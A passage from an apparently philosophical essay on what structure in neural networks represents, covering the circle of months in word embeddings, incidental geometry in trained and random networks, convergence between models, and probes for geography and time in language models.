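If the circle copies the co-occurrence of months, deleting those statistics should destroy it. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set the matrix's score for every pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and built new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Their summary describes removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they changed only the matrix, not the text.

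The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between months were also close to the original scores, which the experimenters had deleted.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January both score high with "ski" and low with "beach", so vectors that reproduce those scores will tend to lie close together, whatever the matrix entry for December with January is. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros as well, but one with 1,000 dimensions has to compress, and it keeps the patterns that many words share.

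Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a latent variable, one that affects the text without appearing in it as a quantity. Each word i has a season t(i) at which it is most common, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − t(i))]

where g averages zero over the year and is largest when t = t(i). Averaging over the year shows that how often two words meet, relative to chance, depends only on the gap between their seasons. The whole seasonal vocabulary therefore has the same circulant pattern as the months. Its eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion makes almost no difference to the leading waves.

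Two smaller tests support this. Ten strongly seasonal words, together with the twelve months, were enough to recover the order of the months after the deletion, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

So the template for the circle, in Ryder's sense, may be a regularity across much of the vocabulary that the time of year explains, rather than the sentences that mention two months. The time of year then looks like one of Ryder's sources of correlation, but this doesn't settle whether the network models the seasons or only the way people write about them.

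### Chords, stars and kinds of animal

The argument about months relies on a symmetry in the scores, which stay the same when every month is shifted by the same amount. Storan and colleagues extend the result to other groups of changes. If a group leaves the scores for a family of words unchanged, the group determines which shapes can appear in the embedding, and the text determines only how strong each shape is.

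Their main new case is music, where they treated the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach as words. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones. Inversion turns the intervals upside down, which swaps major chords with minor ones. If Bach's habits were the same under all these changes, the 300 scores for pairs of chords would reduce to 19 averages. These averages account for 82% of the variation in the scores, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close.

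The theory then predicts the "circle of fifths", in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones (a fifth) apart. The formula for months shows why, at least for the major chords. If chords a fifth apart co-occur most, c(5) and c(7) are large and the strongest wave is k = 5. One semitone then moves a chord 5 × 30 = 150 degrees round the circle. Seven semitones move it 1,050 degrees, which is three full turns less 30 degrees, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours. The predicted positions matched the real embeddings with an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

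Storan and colleagues found the same circle in ChordBERT, a small neural network trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. This is weaker evidence because they estimated the strengths of the waves from the network's own activations. The match shows that the activations have the right symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the training data.

The same caution applies to their third case, the night sky. Other researchers had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. The theory also predicts finer patterns, the spherical equivalents of the faster waves round the year, and Storan and colleagues found them in five of the seven models they examined. In Mistral Large 2, the stars' positions matched the real sky with an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.12 with shuffled labels. The researchers also looked for the sphere in text, where four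 stargazing guides gave a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 with shuffled labels. But they had picked these guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' co-occurrence scores correlated with positions in the sky, so some match was likely. A Wikipedia sample 130 times larger showed no such correlation. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's, and a large model could plausibly have read that much.

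Hierarchies of concepts have a different symmetry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree where, for example, an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They confirm that words closer together on this tree tend to co-occur more. Swapping two matching branches leaves all distances on the tree unchanged, and this symmetry determines the eigenvectors.

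A smaller example uses four words, "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Let each word score 1 with itself, 0.4 with the other word in its pair, and 0.1 with each word in the other pair. The list +1, +1, −1, −1 separates animals from plants. For "bird", the matrix of scores turns +1 into 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2, so the eigenvalue is 1.2. The list +1, −1, 0, 0 separates birds from fish, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The broad division has the larger eigenvalue, so an embedding with few dimensions keeps it first. Nava and Wyart prove that this ordering, from broad to fine, holds for any hierarchy that divides evenly in two at every step, if the scores are positive and fall with distance.

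Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The leading directions in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token, matched the theory much better than they did with shuffled labels. Earlier researchers had found that the step from "animal" to "bird" is roughly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and argued that the model needs this arrangement to change one concept without disturbing the other. Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence model produces nearly the same right angles without performing any task. They conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

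### Is the circle there by design?

Training can give a model a structure that nobody specified. A scale modeler who follows a rule about distances will reproduce the hat on the original figure without needing a rule about hats. Similarly, word2vec follows a rule about dot products, and its word vectors form a circle because the scores those dot products are trained to match are circulant, meaning that they depend only on the words' separation around a cycle.

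Once we set aside the constant wave, the circle for k = 1 removes 85% of the squared mismatch between the dot products and the made-up scores. A circle for k = 2, which puts January and July at the same position, removes only 10%. Training produces the calendar order because that order lowers the loss more than the alternatives do.

Whether this gives the circle a function depends on what confers functions, and on most teleological theories selection does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat training as a kind of selection. On their view, what a configuration of weights does to minimise the loss determines its function, much as an ancestor's success determines the function of a toad's brain state. Butlin (2022) supports part of this comparison in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, which argues that trained networks meet Dretske's criteria for agency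 because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs.

Gradient descent calculates which small change to a network would reduce the loss and makes that change. Unlike natural selection, it involves no population of variants and no reproduction. But what matters for a function is that an item's effect explains why the item is there, and gradient descent seems to meet this condition at least as directly as natural selection does. If noise later pushes January's vector out of place, the loss rises and further updates push the vector back. This resembles the learning from feedback that Shea accepts as a source of functions.

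The better objection is that the resemblance between two vectors may not itself help lower the loss. Two locks that differ slightly need keys that differ slightly, so the likeness between the keys matches the likeness between the locks. But each key only has to open its own lock, and it would do so just as well if the other did not exist. Perhaps months in a language model are like this. January's vector has to produce good predictions after "January", and February's after "February". They may resemble each other only because the two months call for similar predictions.

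For word2vec this objection fails in the ordinary case, because the loss directly compares the dot product of January and February with their score. In the deletion experiment, however, the score for every pair of months is set to 0, so a circle makes the mismatch for those pairs worse. The circle remains only because it helps to fit months to words such as "ski" and "beach". Read strictly, the copying rule makes the similarity between December and January in that embedding an error, even though it matches how the two months really co-occur. Changing the rule to copying what many words have in common would avoid this odd result, but that rule follows from the objective together with the limit on dimensions, not from the objective alone.

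A language model's loss depends only on its predictions and has no term for the dot product of two months' vectors. The keys are therefore a closer comparison, but an imperfect one, because keys do not share parts, whereas all twelve months pass through the same weights. If later layers read "winter" from one direction in activation space, placing December and January close together along that direction lets the same weights handle both, so their similarity would help lower the loss. Whether later layers depend on the similarity in this way is an experimental question, and the results so far are mixed.

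In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents the months as a circle but does not use that circle to do calendar arithmetic. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model could turn halfway round the circle, which is present at the point in the prompt where it reads "August". Instead, at layer 18 it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. A circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The researchers also copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from questions about months into unrelated addition problems. In over 60% of cases, the model then answered with the sum for the month question, such as 14 for this one, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100.

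Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, offer evidence for the other side. They fitted a smooth curve through Llama's activations for the weekdays and another through its output probabilities, and found that distances along the two curves approximately match. When they moved the activations along the activation curve at a late layer, the model's answers changed smoothly from one weekday to the next.

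Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this intervention at layer 2, where most of the processing is still to come. The output barely changed near each weekday but changed rapidly in between. The arcs between days also didn't seem to hold the time of day. Moving halfway towards the next day changed the time the model predicted by about a minute at most, while an equally large change in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and add that this does not make the circle spurious. The result fits the theory of co-occurrence, which fixes a position for each word in the vocabulary, whereas researchers drew the curve between the weekdays.

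The circle's function in a language model is therefore uncertain. It has no known role in the addition, and the smooth effects at late layers may occur only because those layers are close to the output. The circle may still help the model predict that snow is more likely after "January" than after "July", but none of these experiments tests that.

Some philosophers think that a component's function doesn't depend on the history of training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes "deployment functions", which come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A component has such a function if it contributes to the system's intended task, even if nobody knows how. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but on this account forming those structures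 was still the minerals' function. If a company deploys Llama to answer questions about dates, the neurons that add at layer 18 have a function, and the circle has one only insofar as it helps produce the answers. This fits the way engineers talk about faults. But like other accounts based on present contribution, it can give the same circle different functions in two copies of one network.

Training can also continue after a structure has acquired a new use. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, but it became a toy only when the manufacturer began to adjust it for play, for instance by adding colours. Developers also train language models further after the first stage, often with human ratings of their answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the case for states that are about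 the world is strongest in models trained this way. If ratings of answers about dates led gradient descent to preserve or sharpen the circle, the circle would gain a function, even if it had begun as a by-product of predicting text. The densities gained a function in the same way when the workshop chose its new plastic for them.

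## Structure in a network that stands for nothing

The circle of months can be traced to how people write about the year. Much of the other structure inside a trained network comes from elsewhere and, like the density of a model plane, may stand for nothing even when it happens to match something. Such incidental structure causes practical problems because researchers often start from a network's geometry, such as which activations lie close together or which directions vary most, and incidental structure affects both.

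### Changes that leave the output alone

Suppose a layer with two units has the activations (3, 1) for an owl, (3, 2) for a robin and (1, 1) for a trout. The next layer multiplies the first activation by a weight of 2 and the second by a weight of 1, then adds the results, so its outputs are 7, 8 and 3. Multiplying the second activation by 5 and dividing its weight by 5 leaves the outputs unchanged, but the owl's activations, which were closer to the robin's, are now closer to the trout's.

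In general, let h be a layer's activations and W the next layer's weights. If A is any matrix with an inverse, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ changes nothing in the output, because

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

The table shows the stretch and a rotation that takes each point (x, y) to (−y, x). All three versions give 7, 8 and 3.

| Version | Owl | Robin | Trout | Next weights | Owl to robin | Owl to trout |
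|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Stretched | (3, 5) | (3, 10) | (1, 5) | (2, 0.2) | 5 | 2 |
| Rotated | (−1, 3) | (−2, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 |

A rotation preserves every distance, angle and dot product, and so each point's nearest neighbours. It changes only what each unit carries. Other choices of A preserve much less, though points on a straight line stay on a line in the same order, and a linear probe with adjusted weights can still read whatever it could before. If A squashes the circle of months to a fifth of its height, March ends up nearer to September (0.4 of the old radius away) than to April (0.5). The months keep their calendar order around an ellipse, but a month's nearest neighbour in the layer is no longer always its nearest in the year.

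In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full range of this freedom for linear networks with two layers of weights. For one network, which links items to positions in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arrange the items' activations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. Nonlinear networks can have this freedom too. The ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, so it allows the stretch in the table. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the class it assigned to any training image.

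Networks that compute the same function do equally well on all new inputs, so requiring good performance on them does not remove this freedom. Requiring resistance to noisy inputs does not remove it either, because the noise passes through the same overall function. But noise in the weights harms some of these networks more than others. Errors in the later weights do more harm when the activations are large, and errors in the earlier weights do more harm when the later weights are large. Braun and colleagues show that, with suitably scaled noise, the average harm grows with the sum of the squared activations and the squared later weights. That sum is 30 for the original and rotated versions in the table, but 173 for the stretched one.

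If the earlier layer can place the three animals freely, the smallest possible sum is about 22. The activations then lie on a single line in the order robin, owl, trout, with the owl 4 times as far from the trout as from the robin. The outputs differ in the same proportions, so here the geometry does reflect the task. Training that starts from small weights tends to produce compact solutions like this one.

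Even so, the distances may not represent anything. Small activations resist noise regardless of what the distances between them match, much as the layout of the visual cortex may save energy without having the function of matching the visual field. A relation that all the versions share is a better candidate for an exploited relation. In every version, the later weights separate the owl from the robin by 1 and from the trout by 4, however the earlier layer arranges them.

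### Easy features take up more room

If the task doesn't determine how far each feature stretches a layer, something else must. One influence is how hard the feature is to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly, even for new strings.

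In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%, even though each was just one linear step from the output. Variance grows with the square of distance, so the easy feature moved the activations roughly three times as far (√10 ≈ 3.2). A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one.

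Part of the difference arises because the network learns the easy feature first, and that feature's share of the variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The rest seems to arise because there are many ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, and not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each method leaves different intermediate patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its four digits, the difference disappeared.

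How common a feature is in the training data also affects its share of the variance. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the model outputs earlier tend to take up more variance. These biases vary with the architecture and the training method, and can sometimes reverse.

These differences can mislead anyone who compares networks. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, does the same for a second network, and correlates the two sets of similarities. By this measure, a network that computed both features looked much like one that computed only the easy feature. Networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones.

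The features do differ in how the network computes them, and the differences have effects, such as how large an intervention must be to change the output. One might therefore object that "bias" is the wrong word. Lampinen and colleagues accept this but point out that the researcher's conclusions are biased either way. On Shea's account, both features can have content, since the output depends on both, but the tenfold ratio between them represents nothing and does not show that the easy feature matters ten times as much.

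They also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted result, and only someone with the key can see that it is, for example, the right sum. The scheme is designed to keep the visible pattern from revealing the numbers, but the steps still preserve the relations among them. A computation can therefore depend on a structural correspondence that no ordinary study of distances or clusters would find. This differs from the invented relation "kin" because the encryption scheme fixed the pairing before anyone looked at the results.

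### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network's history can affect its internal organisation even when its output is the same for every possible input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture and shows everything the network does. Any unit's activity across all the pixels can also be drawn as an image, which makes the internal steps easy to inspect.

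The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by a small network, and chose one or more as parents for the next generation. There was no target picture, and people often changed direction when something interesting appeared. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving the same architecture new random weights and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

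In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output layer, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, the mouth opened or an eye winked. The same test on the trained network distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry.

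A rotation can spread one feature over many units, so the trained network might be as orderly as the bred one, but along different directions. Kumar and colleagues checked this by examining the directions of greatest variance and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These results make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule out every other description of the trained network.

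Both networks produce a nearly symmetrical skull, but only the bred network seems to use one mechanism for both sides. In the trained network, each side matches the target separately, and the two sides match each other because the target is symmetrical. A researcher who saw only the outputs might wrongly conclude that both networks contain a structure that stands for symmetry.

The comparison is awkward for the idea that copying produces good models. Training copied the picture of the skull into the second, untidy network, whereas nobody gave the first network a skull to copy, so on Ryder's account the untidy network is more clearly a model of that picture. But the training rule specified only the colour of each pixel, so copying gives no content to the patchwork inside the network. The tidy network may be easier to build on, as Kumar and colleagues argue, but that doesn't mean it represents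 a skull.

They suggest that large language models may have the same kind of disorder, which could limit how well the models generalise and learn. This is still a hypothesis. The direct evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture, and the people who bred some of these networks were good at spotting regular shapes.

### What a random network already contains

Some structure is present before training begins. In the experiment with binary digits, for example, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The random weights mixed the digit with the others but did not destroy it.

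In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time (32 in most of these experiments). Researchers then show a language model some passages in which one direction is active and have it write a description, such as "words about snow". The description scores well if a model can use it to tell where else the direction is active.

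Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The descriptions scored close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

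The control suggests that the sparse autoencoder can find structure that was already in the text, because a random network still gives the same word the same starting vector each time. If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, multiplying them by a random matrix changes the directions, but each result is still a sum of only a few.

The two kinds of network did differ in what activated the directions. In the random copies, a direction tended to respond to one word or a handful of words. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range, as expected if they corresponded to more abstract features. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a good average score is not enough to show that training produced what a sparse autoencoder finds, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A random copy serves as a baseline, much as control tasks with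 arbitrary labels do for probes.

Whether the random copies represent anything depends on how strictly "represent" is defined. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a loose sense, common in machine learning, in which any non-constant function of the data represents the data. By this standard, a random network represents its text, but green leaves also represent past sunlight, and there is no basis for calling a representation wrong.

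A random baseline also tests only where a structure came from. If a structure in a trained model would also appear in a random copy, training need not have created it, but the model's later layers may still have learned to rely on it. On Shea's account, the structure can then have content, as an accidental neural cycle can once an animal uses it to time its visits to a fruit tree.

### When separately trained networks agree

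Accidental structure should differ from one network to another, so agreement between networks might seem to show which structure isn't accidental. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Images and texts are like the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover what casts them.

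Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted the overlap. The overlap was greater for better language models. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which they acknowledge leaves a lot to explain. With 1,024 pictures and 10 neighbours for each, that score means about 1.6 neighbours were shared on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

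*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the measurements used as evidence of convergence can also make unrelated networks look alike.

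One cause is width. Another popular score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs in one network with those in the other. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each input resembles itself and hardly anything else. Two unrelated wide networks both have this pattern, which raises their score. The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

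Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeating the whole comparison 200 times. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 thus becomes 0.125. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For the overlap between neighbours it stayed near 0.85.

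Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on the same neighbours for each input but not on the same distances between inputs. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since a full match in distances would imply a match in neighbours. A match in neighbours is still informative, because networks that compute the same function need not have one. In the owl example, a harmless stretch changed the owl's nearest neighbour.

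The correction may remove too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that applying it to the best match among all layers turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85) for the LLaMA-1 models. They could predict the drop from each model's features separately, without comparing the models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, the corrected trend kept its original direction. So the networks may be converging on overall geometry as well.

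Suppose they are. Landau and Keren argue that this wouldn't settle what the models' states represent. They appeal to a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories that base content on causes. If a horse in poor light activates the same state as a dog, correlation alone can't show whether the state represents dogs and is mistaken about the horse, or correctly represents "dog or horse in poor light". A matching state in a second network has the same ambiguity. The scores compare patterns of similarity, so they are compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

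*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a different objection. It accepts that models align but denies that they could be converging on a statistical model of reality, because the distribution of events in the world is not a representation. Huh and colleagues have an answer to this, since they also describe a kind of representation that would be the endpoint. In it, the dot product of two observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

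log [P(a, b) / P(a)P(b)]

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur close together. If every event had exactly one image and one description, this number would be the same for the images as for the descriptions, and a network trained on either could arrive at the same geometry. Colours offer some support. Their co-occurrence in photographs and in text yields roughly the same arrangement, and it resembles the way people perceive colours. Real images and captions are less tidy, because a description of a total solar eclipse may leave out much of what it is like to watch one, and no picture straightforwardly conveys a belief in free speech.

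This argument is defenders' best reply to Landau and Keren. Pixels and words are very different formats, so when networks trained on them separately agree, the agreement probably has a source outside both. On an account like Ryder's, a model represents the regularity that shaped it, so identifying that source is part of determining what the networks represent. Agreement between a vision model and a language model would then be evidence about which regularity shaped them, even if it could not establish their content by itself.

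The reply has force, but the common source need not be reality in general. People choose what to photograph and write about, and the captions in the test describe those same pictures. Learning biases may also make networks agree, because the features that are easiest to learn tend to dominate in all of them. Even a shared source would not determine what counts as a mistake. Suppose a vision model and a language model both place whales close to sharks. Both are wrong if nearness stands for common ancestry and right if it stands for living in the sea, but their alignment score is the same either way.

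## Text or world: which of two matching structures a language model represents

If a language model's activations place Oslo near Trondheim and far from Rome, they match both the map of Europe and a pattern in how people use the three names. A structure that matches one will roughly match the other, because how people write about places follows geography. People writing about Norway, for example, mention fjords and kroner more often than people writing about Italy do. Williams points out that the match with the text may explain what the model does, while the match with the map is a side effect.

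Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the sceptical case in 2020 with a thought experiment. A brilliant octopus taps a telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It can send plausible replies about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and, in Bender and Koller's view, can't represent one. Some philosophers reply that the octopus could learn the structure of the world from the structure of the messages. That reply works only if the structure in the octopus's head represents the islands and not just the messages.

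### Probes for place and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for some of the places and tested it on the others. They did the same for time, using data that included the years in which 37,539 historical figures died.

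Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. With the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, about 0.84 for years of death, and only 0.36 for places within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a high probe score need not mean the model represents where places are. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with one direction in activation space for Norway, another for Italy, and so on. The probe could still score well by multiplying each direction by that country's latitude and adding up the results. It would have learned those latitudes from its training labels rather than from the model.

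A probe that assigns each city the average latitude of its country's cities could predict latitude very well. Oslo, Trondheim, Rome and Milan lie at about 60, 63, 42 and 45 degrees north. A probe that put both Norwegian cities at 61.5 and both Italian cities at 43.5 would be off by 1.5 degrees for each city. The squared errors add up to 9, compared with 333 for always guessing the overall average of 52.5, so R² is 1 − 9/333 = 0.97. Yet the probe's predictions would not show which city in each pair is further north.

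To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not at the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, but conceded that features for larger regions could produce the same result.

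They also found individual neurons that track place or time. When they fixed one such neuron in a smaller Llama model at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out, so later processing depends on the neuron. But the neuron may track the vocabulary of an era as well as its dates, and the experiment does not separate the two.

Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, address a related worry by defining when a network has learned a model. Let α(w) be the data that the world w produces, f the network's computation up to some layer, and g a linear probe. The layer contains a model of some aspect of the world if g(f(α(w))) gives that aspect. The network has *learned*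 the model only if no linear function h gives the same result directly from the data, as h(α(w)). Li and colleagues note that co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding coordinates in a network's activations does not show that the network learned them in this sense.

### What fixed word vectors already contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the missing comparison by replacing the activations with static word vectors, the fixed kind that word2vec produces. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors, without any network processing the name. On Gurnee and Tegmark's places and people, these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in its family, reached 0.87 and 0.78.

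Part of that gap comes from ambiguous names. The static vector for "London" mixes every London, including the one in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. It fits that vector to the words around links to the article and to the other articles it is linked with. Like word vectors, these entity vectors don't change with context, but each belongs to one particular place or person. The table compares results on the items that have an entity vector. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude after subtracting each country's average, which measures how well a probe orders places within a country.

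| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Order within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.36 |

By R², entity vectors do as well as the Pythia language model on places and about as well as Llama on years of death.

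Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry the information about location. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Names further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities, and names further south are closer to "dengue". A probe can combine many such associations to estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of these words is itself a coordinate.

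The probes mostly recover the right country or century. Someone who knew only each place's country, and guessed the average position of places there, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For years of death, which span nearly 2,800 years, knowing only the century would give a score that rounds to 1.00. People in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and writers mention these often, so we should expect word use to produce this kind of sorting. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the probe predicted that continent's coordinates worse than guessing the average would have, whichever set of vectors it used, including Llama's.

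He does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world, only that reading a property off their activations can't show that they have one. The point also applies to newer work by Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026). In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, they used presidential speeches to define an axis from early to late, and found that the vectors commercial models assign to speeches fall along it in roughly the right order. They count this as further evidence that such models represent the real world. But a speech from 1988 also uses different words from one from 2019, so their result needs the same comparison.

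### What larger models add

The language models still have advantages over the fixed vectors. Llama's median error is 758 km, less than a third of that for entity vectors. Pythia only ties with entity vectors on R², but its median error is half theirs. (R² gives large misses heavy weight, so Pythia must place most names more precisely and a few very badly.) The comparison also favours the entity vectors, because they come with the right place or person already identified, which a language model has to work out from the name, and because they were trained on Wikipedia, the main source of the list of places.

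The best evidence for a finer map comes from one of Barenholtz's own controls. He removed from Llama's activations whatever a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude rose from 0.35 to 0.55. When he also removed what the static word vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46. So Llama's activations contain information about where places lie within a country, and the ordinary probe leaves most of it unused, presumably because differences between countries dominate its score. Averaged word vectors account for little of this information, although Barenholtz did not repeat the test with entity vectors.

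Llama also did better than static vectors when whole blocks of years were left out of training. It scored 0.19 for year of death, while every kind of static vector scored below 0. Llama is a small model from 2023, and much larger models may contain much more detailed maps. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, going from 7 to 70 billion weights raised the score for New York City from 0.22 to 0.36.

None of this settles whether a language model represents text or the world, however. A static vector is a poor record of word use, since a word like "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". A language model learns from far more text and takes context into account, so it could beat static vectors just by being a better record of how people write. So although the baseline can show that a probing result is weak evidence for a map, beating it doesn't show that the map is of the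 world.

### What counts as success

Williams uses Shea's account, which ties content to success, to address whether a language model represents text or the world. The answer therefore depends on what the model succeeds at, which for Williams depends on its training.

Pre-training, the first stage of training, favours probable text, so a false but common continuation gets a lower loss than a true but unusual one. True statements are often probable too, but the updates don't depend on whether they are true.

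Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide further training. If reviewers rate answers lower because they are false, the falsehood of those answers helps explain why the model stops giving them. A model trained this way can therefore have the task of giving true answers.

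Williams gives an example in which the Polish government moves the capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it keeps answering "Warsaw" too. It is still succeeding if its task is to predict probable text, but it has started to fail if its task is to name the capital.

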